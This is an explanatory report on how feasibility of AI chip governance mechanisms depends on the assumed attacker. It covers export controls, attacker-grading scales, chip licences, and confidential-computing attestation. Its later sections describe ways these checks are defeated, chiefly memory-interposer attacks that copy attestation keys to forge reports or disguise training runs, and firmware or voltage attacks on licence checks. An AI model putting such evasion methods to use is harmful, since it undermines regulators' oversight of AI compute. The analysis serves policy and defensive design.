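# How the assumed attacker decides whether AI governance mechanisms are feasible

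## What it means to call an AI governance mechanism feasible

An AI governance mechanism is a technical measure or inspection that enforces a rule about AI chips, models or training, or checks that the rule is being followed. Examples include a chip that stops working when its licence expires and a visit by inspectors to count the chips in a data centre. Companies, legislators and researchers disagree about which mechanisms are feasible, and sometimes flatly contradict each other about the same one. Much of this disagreement arises because they don't specify the attacker, meaning whoever tries to defeat the mechanism. A check that catches a firm with sloppy records may not stop a smuggler, and a government laboratory may be able to break a safeguard that smugglers cannot.

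### Chips, training runs and weights

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, describes a training run as a computation, often spread over many chips, that uses large quantities of data to train a model for some task. The run produces the model's weights, a file that can contain billions of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without paying for the training. The chips are specialised processors, and Nvidia is their best-known seller. A large run needs a data-centre cluster of thousands of chips, with links fast enough for all of them to work on a single job.

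Rule-makers concentrate on chips for practical reasons, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, gives the usual ones. Computing power is detectable because a big training run draws a great deal of electricity at a physical site, excludable because a seller can refuse to ship a chip, and quantifiable because one can count arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses such a count to put extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The supply chain also helps: as of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the making of advanced logic chips, so a rule that binds a handful of firms reaches nearly every chip that matters.

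Weights are harder to handle this way because a file can be copied without shipping anything or removing the original. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats computing power and models as separate targets, and distinguishes verification (checking claims) from security (protecting components from unauthorised access or tampering). For weights, the pressing problem is theft. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 imposed chip-style export controls on certain weights. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the weights category in November 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

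### Export controls on AI chips

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping a listed product to certain countries or customers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Its controls on AI chips, which mainly target China, date from 7 October 2022, and it issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) a year later.

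The conditions for an export licence suggest what the controls can do. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offered case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, to exporters seeking to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Applicants had to certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test at least a sample of each shipment before it left the country.

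Export controls apply mostly before a chip leaves the country. Ansari points out that they also depend on the ability to verify who uses a chip after the sale and to detect diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user its authorisation does not allow. The controls don't provide either ability, so mechanisms inside the chip, or inspections around it, are supposed to.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the controls. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The same rule covers renting, since a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without anyone moving it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule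 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this kind of circumvention as the reason for the change. Exporters now also need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12,000,000 on the bureau's scale of total processing performance, which is about 570 chips at 21,000 per chip, the ceiling in the January rule.

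### A dispute over chip tracking

One proposal for closing the gap, the Chip Security Act, has been before Congress since May 2025. It would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of verifying their location, such as signals from the chip or audits at the buyer's site. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's own people reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. By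 the end of November it was requiring specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States to use its own software to show where their chips are, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

Both verdicts could be true. Getting a location report from a willing customer is an ordinary software job, but getting a truthful one from a smuggling ring that physically holds the chip is much harder. It is unclear from the quoted remarks which case the speakers had in mind.

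The feasibility clause in the Chip Security Act also doesn't specify how capable a smuggler a technique must withstand. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, a phrase that also appears in an earlier draft from the House Rules Committee. The clause gives the Commerce Department the goal of reliably verifying whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

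### Three attackers

Most cases involve one of three types of attacker. A careless owner breaks a rule through neglect or for convenience and does not try to defeat safeguards. A motivated company is a firm or smuggling ring that will spend money to evade a rule if evasion is profitable and the authorities are unlikely to catch it. A state with physical access is a government that holds the hardware and can use specialist laboratories, intelligence services and years of effort to attack it. The term "attacker" includes parties with no wider hostility, just as CNAS counts a company that evades a regulation as an adversary.

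| | Careless owner | Motivated company | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Owns the chips and runs the machines | The same, plus front companies and resellers | The same, plus laboratories and perhaps agents inside suppliers |
| Money | Spends nothing on evasion | Spends up to what the evasion earns | Need not make a profit |
| Time | None | Weeks or months, while the chips hold their value | Years |
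| Skill | Ordinary IT staff | Hired engineers, forged paperwork | Chip-analysis specialists, intelligence services |
| Being caught | Has not thought about it | Wants to avoid it | May accept it, depending on who can retaliate |

All three attackers usually have the chip in their possession, whereas most computer security is designed to protect the machine's owner. CNAS warns that the commercial versions of these security technologies typically do not protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The attackers can also help each other. A smuggling ring may sell to a state, and a state laboratory that finds a way round a safeguard can share it with the ring. Researchers have published finer scales for grading attackers, but even this coarse division changes most verdicts on feasibility.

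### The form of a complete verdict

A feasibility verdict is complete when it has the form "mechanism M achieves goal G against attacker A, with probability p, at cost c, for period T." If any of these six parts is missing, two people can agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether the mechanism is feasible.

Whether a mechanism is feasible depends partly on its goal. A sound location check achieves the goal of keeping a chip in Malaysia, but it doesn't keep the chip's computing power from companies based in China, because it does nothing about a tenant who logs in from Shanghai.

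The probability p means little unless the attacker and the goal are specified. Ansari cites classifiers that use a data centre's power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That figure comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise their workloads. The 95% is therefore a value of p for a careless owner, and a regulator can infer very little from it about a motivated company. The probability also depends on the size of the violation. If an inspector checks 50 chips chosen at random from a register of 1,000, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 64% when 20 are missing and 5% when only one is.

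Cost and period tend to get the least attention. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to make governance features on chips secure enough, and Ansari allows about four more years for chips with these features to become widespread. Owners then bear the running costs, including the cost of chips that stop by mistake. The period of protection can end abruptly if somebody finds a class break (an attack that, once developed, works on every device of the same kind at little extra cost). Protection can also decline gradually, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of capability, so even a perfect meter on training runs protects against less.

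### Preventing, detecting and adding cost

Preventing a violation, detecting it and making it more expensive are separate goals, and an attacker can defeat one but not another. A state laboratory might get a chip running without its licence but leave a broken seal that an inspector later finds, so the violation is detected even though it wasn't prevented. A company might fool the inspectors with forged records but still own chips that shut down when their licences expire.

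A company that weighs its options will break a rule when *V* > *K* + *qF*, where *V* is what it gains, *K* is the cost of defeating the mechanism, *q* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the loss if caught. Suppose a shipment of diverted chips brings in $10 million, defeating the safeguard costs $1 million, the chance of being caught is 10% and the penalty is $50 million. The right-hand side is then $6 million, so smuggling pays. Either raising the cost of defeating the safeguard to $6 million or doubling the chance of being caught would bring the total to $11 million, and smuggling would no longer pay.

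The two remedies part ways when the attacker can reuse the work. Spread a $6 million attack over ten shipments and it costs $600,000 each time, the total falls to $5.6 million, and smuggling pays again. The risk of being caught comes back with every shipment. Added cost is therefore a fragile goal wherever a class break is possible, and detection is sturdier, provided a real penalty follows. (The sum assumes a smuggler who knows the odds and cares about them. Some will not.)

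For the careless owner, *V* is a small convenience, so almost any obstacle is enough. For a state, deterrence depends on *F*. A government that never agreed to another country's export controls may lose little if its smuggling is exposed, and in that case detection alone won't deter it. But a government that has signed a treaty it values risks losing the other side's restraint. Ansari similarly recommends making evasion more expensive than compliance for commercial and other non-state attackers, and ensuring that tampering by a state leaves evidence. CNAS thinks that tamper-evident chips, which show visible signs of interference, could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

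Whether detection works also depends on the attacker. The Chip Security Act's list of acceptable mechanisms includes "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that owners who expect an audit can move incriminating items off-site first, and wants random or very short-notice visits. This is a good objection if the owner is a motivated company, but a careless owner would fail even a scheduled audit.

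### A chip with a 90-day licence

Suppose a regulator wants exported chips to run only while they hold a current licence, which it renews every 90 days. The design needs three ordinary security technologies. A cryptographic key is a long number that a computer uses to scramble data or to prove identity. A digital signature uses two related keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer gives out. The signer uses the private key to compute a tag for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the tag matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. Nvidia's H100 already has keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, and it checks the signature on its firmware when it starts.

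The licence is then a signed message with the chip's serial number and an expiry date, which the chip's firmware or a dedicated security circuit checks. An attacker has little hope of forging the signature itself. The openings are elsewhere: in a flaw in the firmware, in physical interference with the chip during the check, in theft of the regulator's private key, or in a lie to the regulator. The verdicts for the three attackers come out like this:

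- Against a careless owner who lets chips drift to an unapproved site and neglects the paperwork, the licence prevents lasting use nearly every time, at the cost of routine renewals, for as long as the regulator keeps the service running.
- Against a motivated company it adds cost and delay without reliably preventing anything, since the company can hunt for a firmware flaw or keep renewing through a front company, and even that much lapses once somebody sells a reusable bypass.
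- Against a state with physical access it cannot be relied on to stop the chips that the state's laboratories open, so its value lies in the slowness of working chip by chip and in any marks that inspectors are later able to find.

Using a front company is probably the cheapest of these attacks, and better chip security would not prevent it. A regulator can withhold a renewal only after learning that something is wrong, so CNAS pairs licences with a way to track who owns each chip and, where necessary, with inspections. If diversions happen at random times within the 90-day licence, a diverted chip has on average 45 days of use left even when the regulator learns of the diversion at once. A shorter licence reduces that average, but the more frequent renewals create more chances for an administrative error to stop an honest owner's chips.

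Ansari's survey grades each mechanism on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Licensing gets two grades, "near-term" if it builds on the security features already in commercial chips and "requires R&D" if it has to resist determined attackers.

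## Scales for grading attackers

Sorting attackers into careless owners, motivated companies and states with physical access is quick, but it puts a three-person smuggling outfit in the same category as a listed cloud company. AI governance researchers use at least three other scales. Security engineers, who design products such as cash machines and smart cards to survive attack, were grading attackers long before AI governance researchers were. The scales don't all measure the same thing, so an attacker can be near the top of one and in the middle of another.

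### Older scales from security engineering

The oldest relevant idea comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a cipher system must not depend on keeping its design secret, because the enemy will eventually capture a copy. Only the key should need to stay secret. The rule suits AI chips, since a buyer can take one apart and employees of the designer, the foundry and the packaging firm already know much of the design. But Kerckhoffs could assume that an army would keep its key away from the enemy, or change it after a loss, whereas a chip that has to prove its identity stores its private key on hardware in the attacker's building.

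In 1991 Abraham and colleagues at IBM described three classes of attacker in *Transaction Security System*, an article about IBM's equipment for protecting electronic payments. Class I attackers are clever outsiders who know little about the system and usually exploit an existing weakness. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders who have specialist training and good instruments, and may have access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, recruit Class II attackers, analyse the system in depth and devise new attacks.

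The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying product security, instead scores the attack. When evaluators find a way to break a product, they assign points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that the attack requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation manual, time adds between 0 points for a day or less and 19 for more than six months. Expertise adds up to 8, knowledge of the product up to 11, access up to 10 and equipment up to 9. The total determines the "attack potential" that an attacker needs: basic below 10, enhanced-basic from 10 to 13, moderate from 14 to 19, high from 20 to 24, and beyond high from 25. A product therefore counts as resistant to moderate attackers only if it has no exploitable weakness that scores below 20.

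An attacker who owns the chip has unlimited access to it, which scores 0. A locked machine room can add up to 10 points to the difficulty of attacking a bank's computer, but it adds nothing if the attacker owns the room.

Adding up the points also hides what kind of attack it is. Suppose an expert breaks a chip in a month with specialised equipment and public documents. That scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, or 14 in total. A proficient technician who breaks it in a day with ordinary tools and leaked copies of closely guarded design documents also scores 14, with 3 for expertise and 11 for knowledge. Both attacks are rated "moderate", though voltage sensors might stop the expert and would probably not help against the leak. Kerckhoffs would have assumed that the attacker already knew the design, which cuts the technician's score to 3.

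A companion guide for smart cards scores the work of finding an attack separately from that of repeating it. Separate scores are useful for AI governance because a class break is hard to find but easy to repeat.

### RAND's five operational capacities

The most detailed scale in AI governance comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for this study of how to stop people stealing weights, and sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same grades to the theft of research ideas. Each grade covers operations roughly as capable as the one described here, or less capable, and the budgets are upper limits.

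| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target organisation | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Many professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority attacks |
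| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has access but not the infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
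| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources | The most capable states, for a handful of their highest priorities |

Each grade describes an operation, and one attacker can run operations at several grades. The top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for very few targets. A threat model for a single smuggled chip therefore shouldn't assume an OC5 operation just because the attacker is China. It should estimate how much China would spend on that chip, which depends on whether the work would unlock thousands of others.

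The budgets don't include everything an attacker can draw on. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 per person, which is enough only because the institution behind it has already paid for much of the tools and infrastructure. RAND warns against estimating a state's costs from the price of an attack on the open market, since states develop capabilities once and reuse them. A company that sets aside $10 million for an attack has an OC4 budget but can't tap a telephone network or promise its hackers immunity from prosecution.

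The OC1 and OC2 definitions assume that the attacker starts outside the target organisation. That is reasonable for guarding weights but wrong for a governed chip, whose owner might have the skills of an OC1 attacker and still be free to open the case, cut the network cable or put the machine in a shielded room. RAND's grades can be used for chips, but each grade needs a note that the attacker holds the hardware.

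### CNAS's three contexts

CNAS grades the context in which a chip will operate rather than the attacker's budget. The context can be minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. In a minimally adversarial context, the chips' holders have little interest in defeating the mechanism. In a covertly adversarial one, they will attack it but need to keep the attack hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they will attack it whether or not anyone finds out.

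The context determines which defences are worth having. A tamper-evident chip can deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because tampering leaves marks, but the chip itself has to withstand an attacker who operates openly. CNAS recommends introducing the mechanisms in stages and gradually relying on them in more adversarial contexts, such as exports of controlled chips to China. It also wants the Commerce Department to decide which security features to require by analysing specific threat models for different export contexts.

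A context can change while the attacker's resources stay the same. A cloud company in Malaysia that depends on American suppliers has good reason to hide any tampering. If Washington blacklists the company, it loses those suppliers anyway and has much less reason to hide tampering. Because the punishment that made detection useful has already been imposed, a regulator who relied on detecting tampering now needs measures that prevent it.

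### Ansari's three tiers

Ansari sorts attackers on AI hardware into three tiers, each with a characteristic set of attacks.

Tier 1 consists of commercial actors that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting requirements. They mostly attack the system's logic, for instance by modifying poorly protected firmware, exploiting a bug in the licence check or rearranging a workload so that a classifier doesn't recognise it as AI training.

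Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions, where the authorities are unlikely to interfere. They can also make selective physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out its secret key, or disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks a licence so that the check goes wrong. Ansari thinks they can carry out such attacks with commercially available tools.

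Tier 3 consists of nation-states with access to semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories. These states can strip a chip's packaging, place microscopic probes on its wires or edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. This work is slow and is done one chip at a time, so Ansari worries more about a state planting a back door during design, manufacturing or packaging, which would affect a whole production run.

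The tiers are convenient because they link each attacker to a list of attacks that an engineer can test. But their names mix who the attacker is with what resources it has, and Tier 2 adds where it operates. This makes it unclear which tier fits a rich company in a strict jurisdiction, or a poor state with no laboratory.

### Where the scales disagree

The table places the careless owner, the motivated company and the state with physical access on each scale. The placements are approximate, particularly for companies.

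| Scale | What it grades | Careless owner | Motivated company | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM classes | People and organisations | No class | Class I or II; Class III if it funds a specialist team | Class III |
| Common Criteria attack potential | One attack on one product | No attack to score | Basic to high, depending on whom it hires | Up to beyond high |
| OC1 to OC5 | An operation's resources | Below OC1 | Usually OC2 or OC3, but with the chip in hand | OC4 or OC5 for targets that matter to it, lower for others |
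| Adversarial contexts | Willingness to be seen | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Covertly or openly adversarial |
| Three tiers | Identity and resources together | No tier | Tier 1 or 2 | Tier 3 |

Only the CNAS scale has a natural place for the careless owner. The other scales start with a deliberate attacker, which makes sense in computer security but is awkward for a regulator, who may find that many violations are lapses. Researchers who start at Tier 1 can reject a cheap mechanism that would have caught most of these lapses.

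The scales differ most over companies. A well-known criminal group with $1 million belongs in OC3, whereas Tier 2 has no upper limit and could include a non-state project with $1 billion. Access to equipment doesn't match the tiers neatly either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that semiconductor manufacturers need failure-analysis methods to inspect and modify chips, and that attackers can use the same methods. Scanning electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's design and possible weaknesses, are also getting cheaper. A chipmaker, or a firm that hires a laboratory serving chipmakers, could therefore carry out some of the attacks that Ansari reserves for states.

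For states, the scales differ in how they treat motive. Ansari's Tier 3 includes a treaty member that needs to hide any tampering, which CNAS would call covertly adversarial. It also includes a state that smuggled its chips and admits no inspectors, which is closer to openly adversarial.

RAND's definitions of the OC grades leave out the attacker's willingness to act, but its feasibility scores include it. RAND had experts score 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for feasibility at each grade, and told them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. A low score could therefore mean that an attacker can't use a method or that it wouldn't dare to, and these call for different responses. If the attacker could use the method but wouldn't dare to, the score will be too low once the attacker has less to lose.

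The scores also describe a single operation, so they understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If each operation has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the top two grades, on which the most expensive security decisions depend.

### Why a single ladder fails

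RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, existing access and infrastructure, and that it combines these into one scale for simplicity. Each grade includes all the capacities of the grades below it. This gives defenders something to build towards, and RAND pairs the five grades with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A single scale also works tolerably well for money, skill and staff, because attackers who have a lot of one usually have a lot of the others.

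An attacker's willingness to be seen doesn't follow the same pattern. Suppose two firms could each gain $10 million by running unlicensed chips. One is a cloud company with plenty of cash and $500 million of business to lose if the regulator catches it. The other is a shell company with $200,000 in the bank, whose owners will dissolve it at the first sign of trouble. The regulator can fit the chips with a lock, which costs $2 million to break and shows no trace, or with a seal, which costs $50,000 to break and gives inspectors a 20% chance of noticing the break.

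The cloud company will pay $2 million to break the lock and gain $10 million. It will leave the seal alone, because a 20% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $100 million. The shell company can't afford to break the lock unless somebody lends it the money, but it can afford to break the seal and has no reason to fear the inspectors.

A scale that ranks attackers assumes that each one can do everything a lower-ranked one can. The cloud company can defeat the lock but not the seal, while the shell company can defeat only the seal, so neither ranks above the other, and adding more levels to the scale won't help. A regulator who ranks them by money will treat the cloud company as the greater threat, buy a stronger lock and perhaps never consider the seal, which would have deterred that company for much less. Using both a lock and a seal would stop both companies, but not an attacker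 with $2 million and no fear of being caught.

The usual terms for tampering involve the same two dimensions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the capability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if the cost exceeds the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all. Both terms therefore depend on the attacker's resources, whereas tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device and the attacker cares about being detected.

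Even RAND's own scale works less well at OC3, which includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. A disgruntled senior researcher has access but not much money, the opposite of a syndicate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a grade because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, although the defensive measures overlap only partly. That makes the grade useful for setting a security budget, but deciding how to spend the budget requires knowing which of the two to expect.

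Scales that grade attackers by their resources are less misleading for model weights than for chips. Catching someone who stole weights doesn't undo the theft, so the defender mostly wants to prevent it, and the attacker's resources are a fair guide to how hard that will be. Chip governance relies much more on detection and penalties, so a scale that leaves out the attacker's fear of exposure omits much of what decides the outcome.

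### One attacker scored on two scales

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, which would stop the chip working unless they had recently received authorisation. It assumes a well-funded non-state attacker that acts covertly, such as a secret project with $1 billion.

RAND's scale counts only the money spent on the attack. A secret AI project with $1 billion would have the budget of an OC5 operation if it spent everything on defeating the off-switches, but it also has to buy chips, electricity and staff. If it spends 1% on the off-switches, that is $10 million, the budget of an OC4 operation. It might hire 100 specialists, though each is another person who could reveal the project. It has no legal cover and no state intelligence service, which keeps it at OC3. It also has the chips in its possession, which none of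 the grades assumes. RAND advises readers to choose the grade that fits best and adjust for the differences, which here probably means OC3 with ten times the usual budget and physical access to the hardware.

On CNAS's scale, the same project is covertly adversarial because its operators want to keep it hidden. That grade would suggest tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections. However, the project can hide the whole building, and inspectors who don't know where the chips are can't examine the seals. Breaking a seal then adds almost nothing to the risk the project already runs, so the attacker treats its own chips as though the context were openly adversarial. The off-switch design is meant to work even in this case, on chips that are in unknown locations, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

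Either grade alone would mislead the designer. OC3 suggests an opponent with $1 million, and "covertly adversarial" suggests one who would worry about breaking a seal. It is safer to describe the attacker plainly, as a non-state project that holds the chips at a site inspectors don't know about, with about $10 million to spend on the attack, perhaps 100 specialists and no help from a state.

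## Attestation when the owner of the chip is the attacker

Attestation is a signed statement by which a device proves its identity and what software it runs. In remote attestation, the device sends the statement to a verifier elsewhere, such as a regulator's server. Many governance mechanisms rely on remote attestation. A regulator might use it to tell which chip is requesting a licence renewal or answering a location check, or to find out what a data centre's chips have been computing. Today's commercial products can protect cloud customers from their provider's software. But the products' makers don't promise protection from the machine's owner, and in 2025 academic researchers showed that an owner could defeat them cheaply.

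### How a chip proves what it is

Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the procedure for the H100, partly by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software. In outline, it works like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the chip can use the private key.
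2. At start-up, the chip measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. It combines these measurements with its built-in secret to derive another private key, the attestation key, and certifies it with the device key.
3. The verifier requests a report and includes a random number, so that the owner can't send back an old report.
4. The chip puts 64 measurements of its firmware and settings into the report and signs it with the attestation key.
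5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because the owner could have tampered with the machine's copy. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. If they differ, the chip is not in the expected state.

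Attestation depends on keeping the private keys secret, since anyone who copies one can sign a report with whatever measurements the verifier expects. Even a genuine GPU report covers only the chip's firmware and settings, so a regulator who wants to know which model the GPU trained needs other evidence.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel's older version, SGX, protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the cloud company's software never receives, and it can attest to which software the virtual machine loaded. As Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks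 Against Secure Enclaves*, a TEE lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data.

Nvidia calls its version confidential computing, and the GPU can't provide it alone. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, specify a host CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent. A protected virtual machine on the CPU holds the customer's program and data. This virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation, sets up shared encryption keys with the GPU, and encrypts the data it sends there. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers.

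This arrangement produces two reports, and only the CPU's can describe the workload. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses it to let a developer prove facts about a model to a regulator, such as which dataset went into fine-tuning, without revealing the dataset. The protected virtual machine hashes the inputs and outputs and adds the GPU's attestation. Intel's signing software on the CPU then signs the result, so the regulator's confidence in what the GPU did depends on an Intel key. On an H100 with an Intel CPU, this added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

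### Whom the products protect

Confidential computing assumes that the customer is honest but that the cloud company's software may be untrustworthy. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the host operating system and even the cloud provider as untrusted, and names theft of model weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. This threat model may still fall short of what a regulator needs, because it mostly assumes that a dishonest owner attacks through software. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a June 2026 guide to running protected models on a customer's own machines, lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things the system doesn't protect against.

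The same guide excludes a malicious virtual machine supplied by the model's developer. This is reasonable in the cloud, where the developer is protecting its own weights. But the developer may be the suspect in governance, so a regulator would have to approve the software in the virtual machine as well as check its signature.

Nvidia also trusts the operator to keep the service available, since encryption can't stop someone from unplugging a server. An owner who wants to hide something can therefore switch off confidential computing and send no reports. Attestation is useful to a regulator only if failing to report has consequences, such as an inspection or a chip that stops working.

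Schneier disagrees with the makers, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The makers promise less in their own documents, but a regulator would need enclaves that protect against someone with physical access.

### Three attacks through the memory slot

In September and October 2025, academic teams disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Current server chips encrypt what they send to memory, but they do so deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always produces the same scrambled result. An observer can learn to recognise particular values without decrypting them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier desktop chips. Intel made the change to raise how much memory it could encrypt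 from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access to the server's memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access to a memory slot, plus control of the operating system |
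| Method | Watches encrypted memory traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Watches encrypted memory traffic |
| Result | Copies an attestation key from a fully trusted machine | Reads, corrupts or replays protected memory | Copies an attestation key from a fully trusted Intel machine, and a program's signing key from an AMD one |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop it. The figure for WireTap comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The equipment fits the $1,000 budget of an OC1 attacker, RAND's lowest grade, although it took university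 researchers to devise the attack.

The researchers tried the attacks on blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation, whoever owns it. These networks are probably the closest existing parallel to a governed chip. On one of them, Crust, a computer is trusted if it can prove that it stores other people's files. The WireTap team showed that an owner with a copied key could fake those proofs, SecurityWeek reports. A company could use the same method to certify a training run that never happened or disguise a real one. When the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory (The Hacker News, 2025).

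Neither CPU maker plans a fix. Intel wrote in its security notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such attacks. AMD told the researchers that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change how current CPUs encrypt memory. Programmers can add randomness to their data before the CPU encrypts it, but this would probably take a lot of resources, and it doesn't help a regulator if the programmer works for the attacker.

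These exclusions leave a gap in Nvidia's design. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks", and one of their stated goals is to stop interposers on memory connections from leaking data or code. But they rely on the CPU makers to protect the CPU's memory, and those makers put interposers out of scope.

### The copied keys belong to the CPU

Schneier's post describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of "all three chipmakers", Nvidia included. This is true of Nvidia's combined system, but Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. They used a copied Intel key to sign a report for a protected virtual machine that didn't exist, then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. The checks passed even though the workload ran on a GPU with no TEE protection.

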